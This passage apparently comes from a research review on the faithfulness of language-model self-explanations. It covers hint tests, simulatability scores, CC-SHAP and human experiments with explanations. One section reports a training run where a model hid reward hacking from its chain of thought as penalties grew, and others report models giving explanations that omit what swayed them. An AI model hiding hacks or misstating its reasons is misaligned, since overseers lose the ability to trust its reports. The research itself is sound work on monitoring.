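The test used StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human rationale for that question is that Chuck Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The table gives average scores for the whole dataset.

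| Rationale | RORA | Same score without the correction | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.115 | 0.121 | 0.024 |
| The same facts plus "The answer is True" | 0.119 | 0.673 | undefined |
| The question turned into a statement | 0.043 | 0.505 | 0.131 |
| "The answer is True" alone | 0.038 | 0.673 | undefined |

Going from a coin flip to certainty is a gain of 0.69, so without the correction, a rationale that only states the answer gets almost the maximum score. With the correction, it scores close to zero, and adding it to the facts barely changes their score. LAS ranks the restated question above the facts. Jiang and colleagues also had people rate rationales by four language models, and RORA ranked the models in the same order as the people did, with GPT-4 first.

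Agreement with human ratings supports a measure of how informative a rationale is, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness. RORA can score facts that a crowd worker collected without any model making a decision. Both corrections are also applied to one answer to one input. The sentence about heart disease would help an observer predict "urgent" for the Northgate letter and has real medical content, so it could do well on either measure, because the mistake appears only when the letter changes.

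### Changing the input

Several tests therefore change the input in a known way and check whether the rationale reflects the change. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues did this in 2023 by inserting words. Suppose a language model labels a letter about back pain "routine", but changes the label to "urgent" when a researcher inserts "private" before "patient". If the new rationale mentions possible nerve damage but not that the patient is private, it has left out something that affected the answer, because the inserted word is the only thing that changed.

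This test catches omissions, but passing it proves little, because a rationale that repeated the entire letter would always mention the inserted word. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that random insertions can also make a text strange or add something irrelevant. A model's response to a strange sentence may not be good evidence of how it makes ordinary decisions.

Matton and colleagues (2025) changed whole concepts rather than single words. In the letter, a researcher might change the patient's age from 70 to 30 and remove the mention of retirement to keep the text consistent. If the label depends on age but the rationales never mention it, they are unfaithful in a way that could matter to patients. Concept tests are better suited to questions about bias than tests that use random words, but changing one concept at a time can miss combinations, such as a drug that is dangerous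 only in pregnancy. When *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied the method to breast cancer records, some of the altered patients were medically inconsistent.

Hint tests add a cue that points to an answer, such as a note on the letter saying that the receptionist thinks it is urgent. If the label switches to "urgent", the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions the receptionist. Turpin and colleagues used hidden cues of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Chen, Benton and colleagues used the same idea with reasoning models in 2025 and reported the result in their title, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning models as models that write out their thinking without a prompt to do so. *Investigating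 Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) cites both hint studies among those that found self-explanations often unfaithful.

The advantage of a hint test is that the researcher knows one real cause of the answer. But the test only works on models that the hint can sway, and these are becoming less common. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this the vanishing signal problem. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness. It can also be hard to decide what counts as mentioning a hint. A chain of thought that ends with "this agrees with the note on the letter" could be read as acknowledging the note's influence or only as pointing out the agreement. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric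 Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, left hint tests out of their comparison of measures because the results depend on what counts as a mention.

### Predicting answers to similar questions

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, examines what explanations reveal rather than what they leave out. If an explanation states the model's real criteria, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

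The researchers used seven datasets. Six are tables of records on topics including heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income and employees who leave their jobs. The researchers turned these records into short descriptions with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The seventh dataset contains moral dilemmas about whom to save in a traffic accident. They drew 1,000 pairs of cases from each dataset. The two cases in a pair differ in at most two features, and the second is a real entry in the dataset rather than an invented variation of the first.

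The model under test answers the first question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, receives both questions and the first answer, and predicts how the tested model will answer the second question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues averaged the accuracy of five different predictor models.

A raw gain in accuracy is hard to compare between models, because a predictor that is already right 95% of the time can improve by only five points. They therefore divided the gain by the largest gain possible and called the result normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

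NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, meaning that the explanations removed 30% of the predictor's errors. An NSG of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative value would mean that the explanations lowered accuracy.

All 18 models, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, had positive scores, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. The predictors' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Larger Qwen models scored better than smaller ones, and the Gemma models showed a similar trend, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models. The conclusion also held when the predictors read the models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users.

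The average benefit varied widely by subject. Explanations removed 42.8% of the errors on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and dataset the researchers found no benefit. They also tested whether the remaining errors were mostly due to randomness, since nobody can perfectly predict a model whose answers to the same question vary between runs. They ran two models repeatedly and calculated the best possible score for a predictor that knew each model's most likely answer. The limit was 91.0% for one Gemma model and 77.8% for one Qwen model, but both had scored about 35%, so randomness doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

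These results might instead arise because any sensible text about heart disease helps a predictor, whether or not it describes the model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, using only predictors from outside both families.

| Family of the model under test | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations | Difference in points (rounded separately) |
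|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped more than another model's, even when that other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Part of the advantage could come from chains of thought that only the model itself had seen, but the Gemma models wrote none and still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

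The table also shows that the advantage is small: explanations from another model that had seen only the question and answer were 88% to 95% as useful as the model's own. Most of the 11% to 37% could therefore come from general knowledge about how such questions get answered, and only a few points are good evidence of self-knowledge. The shared part may still be faithful, because models trained on similar text may well use similar criteria, so one model's explanation can be roughly true of another.

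Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, the lowest of the ten models whose rates the paper lists.

In one dilemma, four men would die if the vehicle continued straight and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill the women. The same principle still required the vehicle to continue, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, again killing the men. Its first explanation had not mentioned sex. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same, so the reversal is less likely to be a chance difference between two runs.

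Despite this case, the income questions suggest that explanations do not mislead mainly by hiding prejudice. An explanation was roughly one and a half times as likely to be highly misleading when the two people differed in education, and somewhat more likely when they differed in occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. On the breast cancer questions, misleading explanations were most associated with radiation therapy, although tumour severity affected the models' answers most. The models often seem to have had trouble explaining how they used legitimate information.

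This is the best evidence that self-explanations contain something true about the models that write them, and it covers several of the strongest models of early 2026. However, the results are averages over yes-or-no questions that mostly come from tables. Even with an average gain of a third, some explanations are misleading, and a patient could receive one of them.

### What the tests take for granted

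Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the usual tests of faithfulness, which involve altering the input and observing the output, don't suit language models at all. Their argument builds on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified behind such tests.

One assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues reply that a language model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, so a single run isn't definitive. This is a fair criticism of many experiments, but repeated runs can address it. Mayne and colleagues calculated limits that show how much of a poor score might be due to randomness.

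The tests also assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change a language model's answer. When adding "private" changes the label from "routine" to "urgent", the word's meaning may be responsible, or any extra word in that position might have had the same effect. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by inserting irrelevant words as a comparison, much as Basu and Chakraborty compared highlighted words with random ones. If a comma would also have changed the label, the rationale about nerve damage is still incomplete, but it would be wrong to conclude that it hides a preference for private patients.

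The remaining assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Language models violate this when they ignore the input and rely on what they learned in training. For example, a model may still call a review negative after every negative word is deleted. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this could count against an explanation that cites those words. But the model could have used the words when they were there and guessed when they were missing. They add that deletions can make a model refuse to answer, and that artificial texts may contain patterns a model can exploit.

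Much of this criticism applies less to Mayne and colleagues, who used real records and changed up to two features at once. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability out of their discussion because they see it as based on faithfulness and plausibility. But a model that reasons differently about two nearly identical patients will look unfaithful by this measure, even if it explained the first decision perfectly.

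If the tests measured one underlying property, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues tried this with a framework called FaithMATE. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA on science and LogiQA on logic. For each question, the model wrote several chains of thought. The researchers scored the chains on one of six measures, then trained the model towards the best chain and, in one version, away from the worst. Afterwards they tested the model on all six.

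Four of the measures alter the chain of thought. In three of them, the researcher cuts the chain short, replaces it with meaningless symbols such as dots, or inserts a mistake and lets the model continue. If the model depended on the chain, the probability of its original answer should fall. A fall from 0.9 to 0.4 scores 0.5. In the fourth, the researcher rewords the start of the chain without changing its meaning, so the answer should stay the same. Another measure compares the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the chain.

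The sixth measure changes the model rather than the text. The researcher trains the model further to make it unlearn the knowledge in one step of the chain, then checks whether its answer changes. If the answer changes for one step out of four, the chain scores 0.25. This method tests the model's knowledge more directly than altering the text does, but it covers only knowledge stated in the chain, so it cannot detect the influence of something unmentioned, such as a letterhead.

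Training on one of the four text-altering measures improved scores on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Training on the unlearning measure more reliably improved scores on the measures that don't change the model, in 24 of 30 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Some goals conflicted. Training models to react to mistakes in the chain made them worse at keeping the same answer after harmless rewording in 8 of 12 cases. A model that reacts strongly to any change in its reasoning will respond to harmless rewording as well as to mistakes.

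The improvements were mostly small. Training on the meaningless-symbols measure raised the unlearning score on OpenBookQA by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 83% of the gain from training on unlearning directly.

In one example that suggests what the training changed, a question asks for a good strategy to improve health, and the model is given the fact that rest is good for health. Before training, one model chose a spa trip while writing that the benefits of a spa are often cosmetic and might not improve health. After training, it chose the same answer and connected it to rest. The new text is certainly a better argument for the answer, but it is less clear whether it better describes how the model chose. Sun, Wang and colleagues don't claim to have shown that any of the measures is valid, so a company that reports a gain on one of them has shown little beyond an improvement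 on that measure.

### When training penalises the written reasons

Mayne and colleagues leave open whether results from ordinary questions apply to a model whose training discourages true explanations. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) provides evidence on this from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the grading. For instance, a model that should write a general program might write one that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results.

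*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage about a small training run that Google analysed, separate from any model it released. In this run, the pressure against hacking also reached the chain of thought. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the chains of thought, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the chain of thought did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

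Someone who monitored only the text would have concluded that the model was hacking less, when it was probably hacking more. In a comparable run where the chain of thought was not graded, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so grading the chain of thought probably caused them to fall.

This was one small run, and even at the end the chain of thought mentioned nearly two thirds of the hacks. Still, it shows that training can unintentionally weaken the link between a model's written reasons and its behaviour. The same could happen to explanations that users see. If people give low ratings to explanations that mention a patient's postcode, the easiest way to raise the ratings is to omit the postcode from the explanation while still using it in the decision.

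### Self-explanations and attribution methods on the same test

Several studies have scored self-explanations and attribution methods on the same test, but they usually don't ask the model for free text, so they don't directly show whether free-text rationales are more faithful than attributions. In an early example from 2023, Huang and colleagues asked for the input words that mattered, according to Doi and colleagues. A test that deletes the cited words from the input can score such a list, but it can't score a rationale like "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", because the input doesn't contain that reason.

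Doi and colleagues had models classify the sentiment of short texts, such as "I hate waking up early", and name the most important word. They then blacked out that word to check whether the answer changed. For comparison, they found the most influential word directly by blacking out each word in turn, much as in leave-one-out scoring.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, blacking out the word the model named changed its answer in 12.4% of texts. Blacking out the word with the greatest measured influence changed it in 34.2%, which is about the most that blacking out any single word could achieve.

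Doi and colleagues then trained the model to name the words their measurements had found. Its success rate rose from 12.0% to 30.0% on new texts about sentiment and from 19.9% to 45.7% on pairs of sentences, but fell from 24.8% to 19.9% on news articles. Training on one kind of explanation also helped with others, such as rewriting the text so that the answer would change. So models can learn to report their own behaviour more accurately, at least when the report is a single word.

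Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, made a larger comparison with more recent models. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, for example whether a record for a Nikon D850 and one for a Nikon D750 describe the same camera. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ten datasets. They asked the models for a numerical score for each field or word, and for an altered pair of records that would reverse the answer. They compared these explanations with those from LEMON, CERTA and MINUN, three existing methods that change the records and run the model again.

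To test the scores, they removed 10% to 90% of the fields or words, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly the model's performance fell. They summarised this as an area under a curve, where lower is better. For scores on whole fields, the area was 0.15 to 0.32 for self-explanations and below 0.1 for LEMON and CERTA. When the changes were to whole fields, the altered records from self-explanations reversed the answer in 63% to 81% of cases, compared with 82% to 100% for the existing methods.

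The self-explanations were also unstable. Different prompts often produced quite different rankings of the same fields, and the scores for fields agreed poorly with the scores for the words inside them. With two of the three prompts, Claude's scores were far less faithful for wrong answers, which are the ones people most need to understand.

However, this test suits the existing methods, just as deletion tests suit LIME, because these methods also change the input and run the model again. CERTA keeps copying values from another record until the answer changes, which helps explain why its altered records always worked. It also needs many runs of the model, while a self-explanation comes with the answer. None of the three methods uses attention or gradients, so the study doesn't show that a heat map made from either would beat a self-explanation. It might not, since gradient scores did poorly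 on some deletion tests.

In the only part of the study that used free text, Teofili and colleagues asked the models to describe precisely how they had calculated their scores, and collected 20 responses from each. Llama's descriptions changed from record to record. Claude's described a rule of thumb, in which fields that differ between the records get positive scores and fields that agree get negative ones, and stated that it had not run a formal method. GPT-5's usually described a full run of LIME, complete with formulas, although several labeled the numbers "illustrative placeholders". The LIME account can be rejected without further testing, because LIME requires running a model on many altered copies of the input and GPT-5 had written its scores in a single response. Claude's account could also be wrong, but it is simple enough to check against the scores.

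## The case for combining scores and sentences

Attribution scores are computed from the model's own numbers but can be hard to understand, while a rationale is easy to read but may have little to do with how the model produced its output. Some researchers therefore want to combine them. Sun suggests that highlighted input words could help connect a model's behaviour to sentences about it. For the letter-sorting model, an accurate combined explanation that the clinic's staff could act on might be: "The label is 'urgent' mainly because of the Northgate letterhead. The words about chest pain made little difference."

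Whether such a sentence is true depends on whether the scores describe the model accurately and whether the sentence describes the scores accurately. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, call the second property explainer-faithfulness, where the "explainer" is the method that calculates the scores. A sentence can be explainer-faithful and still false, for example if the letterhead mattered but a plain gradient gave it a score of zero, and the sentence reported that it didn't matter. Merely showing a heat map next to a sentence, as in one condition of an X-ray experiment in the next section, doesn't connect the two.

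### Turning scores into sentences

The most direct way to combine scores and sentences is to calculate the scores and then describe them in words. Feldhus and colleagues tried this with two BERT classifiers, one that labels film reviews as positive or negative and one that sorts news articles into four topics. They calculated the scores with integrated gradients and compared explanations presented as a heat map, as words selected by a separate extractive system (for the reviews only), and as two kinds of sentences.

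For the rule-based sentences, a program found the highest-scoring words and phrases and inserted them into templates. For the others, GPT-3.5 received the text with a score after each word, as in "definitely (0.75) a (0.14) girl (-0.31) movie (0.15)", and wrote a free-text explanation. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics read the texts with one kind of explanation at a time. They guessed which label the classifier had assigned and rated the explanation from 1 to 7.

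| Explanation | Reviews: correct guesses | Helpful | Easy to understand | News: correct guesses | Helpful | Easy to understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 90.8% | 4.73 | 4.35 | 79.8% | 5.26 | 5.02 |
| Extracted words | 85.9% | 4.19 | 4.00 | – | – | – |
| Rule-based sentences | 87.5% | 4.46 | 4.67 | 79.5% | 4.65 | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 sentences | 94.1% | 5.80 | 5.88 | 77.6% | 5.63 | 5.77 |

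People rated the GPT-3.5 sentences the most helpful explanations for both kinds of text. On news articles, though, the sentences were the least helpful for predicting the classifier's label. People guessed it correctly slightly less often with them than with heat maps, and the gap was wider when the classifier was wrong (64.5% against 70.2%).

GPT-3.5 also made mistakes in describing the scores. In one explanation it named "group" and "growth" as important, although they had some of the lowest scores in the text. It changed "good premise" in a film review to "bad premise". In more than a quarter of the reviews it misinterpreted negative scores, often because it confused a negative score with a negative review. It also tended to omit high-scoring words that make poor reasons, such as "the" or "of". A newer model would probably copy numbers more reliably, but these omissions are harder to dismiss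 as carelessness. They make the explanation more sensible, but the same habit would also leave out the letterhead.

The good result on reviews may have nothing to do with the scores. GPT-3.5 had the classifier's label when it wrote its sentences. The researchers deleted the label and close synonyms from them, but a phrase such as "the reviewer enjoyed these aspects" still reveals the label, which is the leakage problem again. GPT-3.5 also had the review itself, and in more than half of the cases where the review classifier was wrong, it wrote that the label seemed doubtful. That warning is useful to a reader, but it comes from GPT-3.5's assessment of the review and not from the classifier's scores.

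The rule-based sentences had none of these problems. They are true to the scores by construction, but people found them less helpful than heat maps. In a questionnaire afterwards, eight of the participants rated summaries of the text 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness and background associations 4.50, but numerical scores only 2.38. Readers most wanted material that the scores can't supply, and GPT-3.5 mixed it in, adding associations to 90% of its explanations of news articles. I think the main difficulty with describing scores in words is that the parts people like best have no score behind them, and the text doesn't mark which parts those are.

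Better prose might still help people use the scores. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. The forecasts came from a set of decision trees rather than a neural network, and the scores came from SHAP. The model's inputs were the consumption in each of the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays.

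SHAP asks how much the forecast changes when the model learns the value of one input, and averages the answer over every order in which it could learn them. With *n* inputs, the score of input *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

Here *S* runs over all sets of the other inputs, *f*(*S*) is the forecast when only the inputs in *S* are known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i*. Suppose the forecast is 150 kWh with nothing known, 180 with only last week's consumption known, 140 with only the holidays known, and 160 with both. Last week's consumption adds 30 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 25. The holidays get −15 in the same way, and 150 + 25 − 15 gives the forecast of 160.

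GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a short narrative of the SHAP scores for each of 60 weeks. Narratives from this procedure had received quality ratings above 4 out of 5 in an earlier study. The same two models then acted as readers, with no human participants, and made 2,730 judgments on five tasks, with and without the narratives. In each comparison below, the readers had the inputs, the forecast and the SHAP scores in both conditions, so the difference shows what the narrative added.

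| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, with a placebo for comparison | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo: 45.8%) |
| Predict how changed inputs would move the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Judge reliability: normal inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% |
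| Judge reliability: corrupted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the small gains was statistically significant, but with only 60 weeks the experiments could have missed a modest benefit. On one task, average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 on a five-point scale with the right narrative and to 3.90 with a placebo narrative about a different week, although the second increase narrowly missed significance. The narratives did not clearly raise confidence on the other tasks, so the evidence that they create false confidence is fairly thin.

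The last row is more worrying. Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the inputs by making past consumption far too low in winter and far too high in summer, then recalculated the forecasts and scores. The narratives described the new scores as if they made sense, and the readers spotted half as many of the unreliable forecasts. Even if a narrative described the scores accurately and the scores accurately reflected the model, the reader could still be worse off because the model's inputs were corrupted. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the narrative.

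It's hard to know how far this applies to people. A language model can read a table of SHAP scores about as easily as a paragraph, so the paragraph adds little for it. Someone who can't read the table might gain much more from the paragraph. But fluent writing may also sway people more than it sways models, which is why Lukassen and colleagues think the problem could be worse with human readers.

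### Letting scores guide the writing

Another approach uses the scores while the model writes its own explanation, so that it draws on the words that mattered. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced G-TEx, which builds the scores into the network. G-TEx uses T5 and BART, two older language models in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output.

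The researchers begin by training a model only to choose labels. They find the attention head in the decoder's last layer that matters most for the label, and use its weights to select important words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases from the input. They turn the selection into a graph, in which every token is a point and lines connect the selected ones. Then they insert an extra layer three quarters of the way up the encoder, which mixes each token's list of numbers *h* with those of the tokens connected to it:

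new *h* = σ(*W* · [*h*, average *h* of the connected tokens])

The square brackets join the two lists into one, *W* is a table of learned numbers, and σ is a simple function applied to each result. Finally, training with human explanations as examples teaches the extended model to write a label followed by an explanation. In the race dog example, a line between "track" and "yard" would add information about each word to the numbers for the other, which should make the model more likely to explain why the two words clash.

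Faithful scores don't guarantee a faithful explanation, because the scores describe the label-only model. The model that writes the explanation has an extra layer and further training, and it chooses its own label. It may well come to rely on the selected words, since it receives the graph before it answers, but that would need a separate test.

Yuan and colleagues used the word-insertion test from the previous section. Among e-SNLI examples where an inserted word changed T5's label, the explanation failed to mention that word in 47.7% of cases with ordinary training and 33.3% with pairs of phrases. Just listing the selected phrases at the end of the input lowered the rate to 42.9%, so the graph contributed to the reduction.

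Their largest reported gain was on ComVE, where the model picks which of two statements goes against common sense. The share of all BART's examples with an unfaithful explanation fell from 70.5% to 58.3%. But that share also falls when inserted words change the label less often, which accounts for most of the 12-point drop. Among the examples where the label did change, the failure rate only fell from 91.1% to 87.9%. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, all of BART's explanations failed the test with or without the graph.

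Human ratings differed only slightly between the versions of T5. Three doctoral students rated 100 explanations from each version on a scale from 1 to 7. On e-SNLI, overall quality was 6.28 with ordinary training, 6.37 with pairs of words and 6.06 with single words. On ECQA, the figures were 5.53, 5.61 and 5.20. The raters agreed poorly with one another about overall quality, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little.

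CLUE, from Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, needs no training and has a different target. It explains why a model is unsure about a claim when the evidence conflicts. It first measures the uncertainty as entropy, calculated from the probabilities *P* that the model gives to "supports", "refutes" and "neutral":

*u* = −Σ *P*(label) log *P*(label)

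Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.10.

CLUE then finds pairs of phrases that the model links, either between the claim and a piece of evidence or between two pieces of evidence. It uses the weights of one important attention head in the last layer to group strongly linked tokens into phrases. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE puts the three highest-scoring pairs into a prompt, and the model generates a verdict and an explanation of how these agreements and conflicts affect its certainty. A second version also changes the model's attention while it generates the text. In 100 heads, it multiplies the weight on every token outside the chosen phrases by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. If the phrases originally had 20% of a head's attention, they end up with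 96%.

To test faithfulness, Sun, Warren and colleagues inserted words and measured the correlation between how much a word changed the entropy and whether the explanation mentioned it. They tested three models with 9 to 14 billion parameters on two fact-checking datasets. Explanations from an ordinary prompt had correlations between −0.13 and −0.03, so they were slightly more likely to mention the words that mattered less. The correlations were between 0.01 and 0.09 with CLUE's prompt, and between 0.02 and 0.10 with the changed attention. The improvement is consistent, but even a correlation of 0.10 is very weak.

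The explanations also often departed from the scores. Even with the changed attention, they mentioned only 15% to 44% of the phrase pairs they were given, and 20% to 77% of the pairs they mentioned were not among those given. When CLUE selected a fragment of a phrase or GPT-4o mislabelled a pair, the error could pass into the explanation. It is also unclear whose reasoning the explanation describes. Attention can indicate that the model linked two phrases, but the judgment that they disagree comes from GPT-4o. The method works nearly as well when Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models tested, does the labelling, which would at least keep the judgment within the same model.

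Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims: one from the ordinary prompt and one from each of CLUE's two versions. A CLUE explanation ranked first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time. Random rankings would have put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time, because two of the three were CLUE's. People probably found CLUE's explanations somewhat more helpful and less repetitive, but the result for overall quality is no better than chance. They slightly preferred the CLUE version without the changed attention, which was also less faithful.

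### Checking sentences against scores

Scores can also be used to check an explanation the model has already written. If the letterhead determined the label but the words about chest pain determined the explanation, the explanation is suspect. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) turns this idea into a measure called CC-SHAP.

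The measure uses SHAP to calculate how much each input token contributed to the answer, and does the same for every token of the explanation. Since these numbers can differ greatly in size, it divides each contribution by the total of their absolute values:

*rⱼ* = φ*ⱼ* / Σ*ᵢ* |φ*ᵢ*|

CC-SHAP averages the contributions over all the tokens of the explanation, which leaves one list of contributions for the answer and one for the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 if they have the same proportions, around 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they tend to point in opposite directions.

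Suppose the letterhead, the chest pain and the rest of the letter contributed 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the label "urgent". If their contributions to the explanation were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, CC-SHAP would be 0.26. If they were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it would be 0.99.

Parcalabescu and Frank applied the measure to 11 models from the LLaMA 2, Mistral, Falcon and GPT-2 families, with 100 examples from each of five tasks. Most averages were close to zero. On e-SNLI, the averages for explanations written after the answer ranged from −0.11 to 0.18. The chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral usually scored higher than the versions without chat training, and larger models did not score consistently higher than smaller ones.

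Low scores don't necessarily mean that the explanations were false. Writing a sentence involves grammar and word choice as well as reasons, so some input words will affect the explanation but not the answer. But the older tests were no easier to interpret. On e-SNLI, between 1% and 65% of the smallest LLaMA 2 model's explanations passed, depending on the test. In several tests, GPT-2 passed on either all or none of the examples because its answers hardly ever changed when the researchers altered the text. CC-SHAP avoids this problem by comparing contributions directly, but it takes about four minutes per example.

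Parcalabescu and Frank think CC-SHAP and all the older tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's answer and explanation fit together, and not faithfulness itself. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could use the same input words for its answer and its explanation but process them in quite different ways.

CC-SHAP can also go wrong in a simpler way, because it doesn't account for what the explanation means. Suppose the letterhead leads the model to output "urgent" and also makes it more likely to write that chest pain can be a sign of heart disease. The letterhead would then have a high score for both the answer and the explanation, so CC-SHAP would be high even though the explanation doesn't mention the letterhead. A person would have to compare the sentence with the scores to notice the omission.

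Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, went further and trained models to improve their agreement. They replaced SHAP with two faster methods, LIME and a version of integrated gradients, and collected about 428,000 explanations of 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions from two Llama models. Instead of cosine similarity, they mainly used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the *m* input tokens by importance:

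agreement = 1 − 6 Σ *dⱼ*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

Here *dⱼ* is the difference between token *j*'s rank for the answer and its rank for the explanation. In one example, the model chose the answer "windy", mainly because of the words "sails" and "windy". An explanation that wind fills the sails scored 0.25 for agreement, while one that emphasised calm seas scored 0.08.

For each question, the researchers trained the model to prefer the explanation with the highest agreement out of five over the one with the lowest. With LIME scores on ECQA, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average agreement from 0.18 to 0.21. The average for the worst of the five explanations rose from 0.05 to 0.08, a relative gain of 57%, but was still very low. Accuracy changed by at most 1.5%. Training only on the explanations with the highest agreement lowered the average agreement to 0.11.

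The improvement carried over to other sets of questions, but there is little evidence that it would help anyone judge an answer. Before training, agreement was almost the same for right and wrong answers (0.186 and 0.182 for the larger model on ECQA). Three people found the explanations about equally plausible before and after training. Admoni and colleagues leave open whether users would benefit.

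The improvement mostly did not carry over from one scoring method to another. A model trained to agree with its LIME scores showed little or no gain with integrated gradients, and vice versa. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the methods capture different notions of importance. They doubt that the training merely exploited quirks of one method, because cosine similarity also improved, but cosine similarity is only another way of comparing the same scores.

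Their own figures suggest that the disagreement is severe. When LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same five explanations, they chose the same one as best about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%, which is no better than chance. At most one of the methods can then be a good guide to which explanation fits the model, and training on the other teaches the model to match that method's errors. If a method wrongly attributed the label "urgent" to the chest pain, training on its scores would favour explanations that draw on the chest pain, and the sentence about heart disease would score well.

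## Experiments with people: medical images and picture classification

A heat map and a rationale can also appear side by side with nothing to connect them, so the reader has to compare them. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested this arrangement, and each kind of explanation alone, with doctors and medical students reading chest X-rays.

### The X-ray experiment

The 85 participants came mostly from Britain and Romania. All had some training in reading chest X-rays, but none was a fully qualified radiologist. Kayser and colleagues wanted people who knew enough to disagree with a model but could still benefit from its help.

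Each case consisted of an X-ray, some information about the patient, and a model's advice, which named a single finding such as pneumonia. Participants rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. Each participant read 80 cases, 20 in each of four conditions: advice alone, advice with a Grad-CAM heat map, advice with a rationale, and advice with both. The order of the conditions was random, and the best-performing fifth of participants earned double pay.

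Participants believed they were working with four different models, but one classifier gave all the advice, and it was right 70% of the time in every condition. The researchers also spread the images evenly over the conditions, so differences in accuracy between conditions can't be due to better advice or easier X-rays.

The rationales came from a text generator attached to the classifier and trained on sentences from hospital radiology reports. The generator received the image and the label the classifier had already chosen, so the system followed the predict-then-explain order. The experiment measured only whether people made better decisions with the rationales, and nobody tested whether the rationales were faithful to the classifier.

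### Correct advice and correct explanations

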